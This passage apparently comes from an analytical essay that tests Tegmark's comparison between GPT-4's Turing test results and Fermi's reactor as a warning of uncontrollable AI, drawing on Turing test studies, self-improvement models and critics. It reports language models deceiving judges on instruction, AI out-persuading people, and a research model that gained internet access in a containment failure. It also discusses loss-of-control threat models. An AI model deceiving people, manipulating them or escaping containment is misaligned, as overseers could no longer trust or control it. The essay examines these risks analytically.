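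## Whether passing the Turing test is a comparable sign

Tegmark's argument depends on GPT-4 having passed or nearly passed the Turing test, and on passing being evidence that uncontrollable AI is near. Experiments largely support the first claim but give much less support to the second.

### What the experiments found

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, ran the main experiments. Before these experiments, no machine had passed a controlled Turing test. The Loebner Prize, an annual contest for chatbots, ended in 2020 after 30 years and never awarded its grand prize.

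For *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), Jones and Bergen set up a public website where visitors exchanged typed messages with one partner for up to five minutes and then guessed whether it was a person or a machine. They gave GPT-4 various prompts, which are written instructions about how to behave. Visitors took it for a person in 6% of conversations with the worst prompt and 49.7% with the best, which told it to be young and sassy, make spelling mistakes and be bad at maths. Jones and Bergen called the result ambiguous, partly because a machine would also score 50% if visitors guessed at random.

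*People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) dealt with that problem. The researchers paid 500 people to take part, assigned them to groups at random and fixed the criterion for passing in advance. To check whether judges were just guessing, they had some talk to ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. ELIZA fooled only 22% of them, whereas guessing would have produced about 50%. GPT-4 fooled 54%, so it passed. Real people were judged human more often, at 67%. GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, scored 50%, which was not significantly different from GPT-4's score.

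Turing's own version is harder for the machine, because the judge questions a person and a machine at the same time and can compare them. In earlier tests of this kind, judges identified older language models more than 90% of the time. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), whose main results they first released in 2025, Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 such games. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was prompted to act as an introverted young person who uses slang, judges picked it over the actual human in 73% of its games. Some critics think five minutes is too short for a game, so Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 15-minute games, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then.

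| Test | Format | AI taken for the human | ELIZA taken for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | One partner, up to 5 minutes | GPT-4, best prompt: 49.7% | 22% |
| 2024 | One partner, 5 minutes | GPT-4: 54% | 22% |
| 2025 | Person and machine together, 5 minutes | GPT-4.5: 73% | 23% |
| Repeat, published 2026 | Person and machine together, 15 minutes | GPT-5: 59% | 17% |

A model also passed a small Finnish test, *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), in which the judges were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. Passing is harder in speech. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), the best system sounded human to English-speaking judges 37.8% of the time, compared with 86.7% for real speakers, although several of the systems tested were already old.

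Tegmark's standard in the Sana interview was that machines can "fool a lot of people", which GPT-4 met. It is less clear whether GPT-4 would have passed in Turing's own three-party format, because Jones and Bergen did not test it that way. They tested GPT-4o, a later version, but without giving it a persona to play, and it won only 21% of its games.

### Why a pass rate is not like k

A Turing test pass rate depends on the prompt and the judges as well as on the machine, whereas anyone who measured Fermi's pile properly would have found the same multiplication factor. GPT-4.5 won 73% of the time when Jones and Bergen gave it a persona, but 36% when they told it only to convince the judge that it was human. ELIZA did slightly better than GPT-4o, a far more capable system, partly because some judges thought ELIZA was too rude or sarcastic to be AI. Jones and Bergen expect results to keep changing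 as people's ideas about machines change.

The judges made small talk in 61% of the three-party games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, so they weren't mainly testing intelligence. Judges who picked a witness as human because it didn't know something were right more often than most. To pass, a model therefore has to hide much of what it knows. In the UC San Diego news article *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness.

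The bigger difference from 1942 is that physicists had a theory to connect their measurement to a bomb. The theory had gaps, as the trouble with plutonium in 1944 showed, but they could list most of what they still had to build and start building it. There is no theory of how far a machine that converses like a person is from superintelligence. Fermi's team could extend a curve to find the layer at which the pile would sustain a chain reaction, but nobody can use a series of pass rates to find the year in which people lose control of AI. GPT-5 even scored lower than the older GPT-4.5, though in longer games.

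There is also no agreed point at which a machine becomes superintelligent. The explosion at Trinity was unmistakable, but people could argue for years about whether a machine is superintelligent, especially if it is brilliant at some tasks and poor at others. Loss of control is a somewhat clearer endpoint, but it too can be partial or temporary.

The test does measure deception, an ability that bears directly on control. Jones called it "a game about lying for the models", and an AI that people could not control would probably be good at misleading them. But these models lied because the experimenters told them to, and they mostly needed a detailed script to do it well. They were far from deciding for themselves whom to deceive and working out how.

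### Language and self-improvement

Tegmark can reply that he doesn't need an exact theory if language and common knowledge were the largest obstacle. He said in the Sana interview that most of his colleagues had expected this obstacle to last for decades, because they assumed machines could not master language until scientists understood the brain. He compared this to someone in 1900 insisting that nobody could build a flying machine without first building a mechanical bird. AI developers found an easier way for machines to master language, as engineers had done for flight.

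This is good evidence that experts can badly overestimate how long a breakthrough will take. It is weaker evidence that no equally large obstacle remained, since Tegmark thought the models still lacked abilities that brains have, such as learning from far fewer examples. The rapid progress since then supports his view, but nobody could have predicted it from GPT-4's conversation in 2023.

The reply also makes the Turing test less important. If mastering language and knowledge was the breakthrough, GPT-4's ability to translate, write code and answer questions was better evidence of it than its ability to pass as human by posing as a teenager who is bad at maths.

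AI that speeds up AI research is a closer parallel to a chain reaction. In a simple model, each advance makes possible an average of k new advances of the same size. While k is below 1, people have to keep supplying new ideas, much as stray neutrons kept Fermi's unfinished pile going. The AI multiplies their output by 1/(1 − k), so k is 0.5 if output doubles and 0.9 if it grows tenfold. At k = 1, research would sustain itself without people.

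This resembles the gradual self-improvement that Tegmark described, in which progress would "take off even faster" once there were no humans "in the loop". Much of that shift had happened by December 2026, when AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies and doing a growing share of their research.

Researchers cannot yet measure k for AI research, because they have no agreed way to count advances or to tell how much of each one is due to AI. It could also fall as the easier discoveries run out. This version of the comparison places the equivalent of 2 December 1942 later than Tegmark does, on the day AI research no longer needs people. GPT-4 helped people write code, but it did not keep AI research going by itself, and passing the Turing test is at most an early step towards that day.

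### What critics of nuclear comparisons object to

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject most of Tegmark's premises. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they say nuclear weapons are the wrong comparison for AI, except for military AI. For accidents with otherwise harmless AI, they prefer a comparison to nuclear power. They were discussing nuclear comparisons in general, and their objection does not quite fit Tegmark's comparison, which starts with a reactor and uses the bomb to represent AI that nobody controls.

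Narayanan and Kapoor's wider argument does apply to Tegmark. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, describes a long chain of causes between a new AI ability and its effects on society. Companies have to turn the ability into products, people have to learn to use them, and institutions have to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor think the benefits and risks come when people deploy AI, so society has many chances to intervene. They consider superintelligence either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition, and doubt that people would necessarily recognise AGI even after it was built. They also think that controlling advanced AI does not look especially hard. If they are right, there is no single event that passing the Turing test could show to be near.

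They do not expect self-improvement to change this, since an AI cannot remove obstacles in the outside world by redesigning itself. That argument still stands, but their judgement that the field was "nowhere close" to self-improving AI looks much weaker after a year in which AI took over so much of the work. They also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Giving to charity is only loosely against one's interests, but the result counts against the prediction.

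*Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, calls it misleadingly simple to equate AI with the sudden effects of a nuclear attack, and warns that doing so encourages all-or-nothing thinking. This objection mostly doesn't apply to Tegmark, who compares GPT-4 to a harmless reactor.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Common objections to the comparison are that AI has many uses while a nuclear weapon has one, that AI is harder to detect, and that its development is fast and hard to predict. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the two things differ a lot, because it can supply concepts, warn against policies that failed, or make ambitious proposals easier to discuss.

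That defence applies when Tegmark uses the reactor to persuade people to prepare, but it doesn't justify his "few years" forecast. A forecast based on another technology is reliable only to the extent that similar factors determine how fast the two develop. How quickly the bomb was built depended mostly on factories and government money.

In one of the historical studies that Hatz reviews, the philosopher Toby Ord looked at how Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project and concluded that rivals in AI would stay close behind one another even with very tight security. The leader would then have little time for safety research just before building powerful AI. If Ord is right, even a reliable warning a few years ahead could come too late, which is a reason not to wait for a canary at all.

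### Another lesson from the same reactor

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are at least as worried as Tegmark, but they use CP-1 to make a different point. In the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that the project had no containment building and no thick book of safety rules, and that young men waiting for their draft notices stacked the bricks. Conant is said to have turned white when he heard about it.

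Yudkowsky and Soares argue that Fermi's understanding of the pile kept it from melting down. He knew how far the self-sustaining point was from prompt criticality, and he stopped between the two. Inspectors and safety manuals would have been little use without that understanding.

They admit that Fermi could have been wrong. In 1954 the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb exploded with three times the expected force, because its designers had assumed that one form of lithium in it would not react. They say a similar surprise in Chicago could have left part of the city uninhabitable.

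Yudkowsky and Soares think people understand AI far less well than Fermi understood his pile. They therefore agree with the objection that no theory connects today's AI to superintelligence, but draw the opposite conclusion from it. In an imaginary dialogue, one character says that scientists can't agree on how many bricks are dangerous, so there is no reason to stop. The other replies that not knowing the threshold is a reason to stop adding bricks.

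That justifies caution if there is good reason to think a dangerous threshold exists. But it doesn't support Tegmark's claim about timing, because we can't say GPT-4 was a few years short of the threshold if nobody knows where it is.

### Counting 957 days from GPT-4

The Trinity test came 957 days after CP-1. The same interval after GPT-4's release on 14 March 2023 gives 26 October 2025. Tegmark rounded the gap to three years, which would make the date March 2026.

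No AI equivalent of Trinity had appeared by either date. In October 2025 Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, whereas a superintelligent one would presumably have succeeded on nearly all of them. Tegmark said that month that superintelligence did not exist yet. The comparison was therefore wrong about the date if read literally as a three-year countdown from GPT-4.

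In November 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3% on the same index, more than sixteen times the best result of 13 months earlier. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers unsolved since 1859, was proved with AI that same month. Yet Claude's work on most of the freelance projects still fell short of a professional's. With results this uneven, it is hard to imagine everyone agreeing on the day superintelligence arrives.

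The event closest to what Tegmark fears came in September 2026, when an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access. According to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. People noticed the problem and stopped the work, so this was a failure of containment rather than a lasting loss of control. It counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the risks come with deployment, because it involved a research model.

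Tegmark said only that people "might have a few years", and that looser claim is still open. When those years end depends heavily on which AI event is treated as the equivalent of the reactor. If it is the controlled test that GPT-4 passed in May 2024, a period equal to the 957 days from Chicago Pile-1 to Trinity would end between mid-December 2026 and mid-January 2027. If it is GPT-4.5's win in Turing's own format, the period would end in late 2027. Several studies in Hatz's review start instead from the discovery of fission, about six and a half years before Trinity, and the same interval from GPT-4 ends in late 2029. "A few years" could cover all of these dates, so only several more years without a loss of control would count seriously against the claim.
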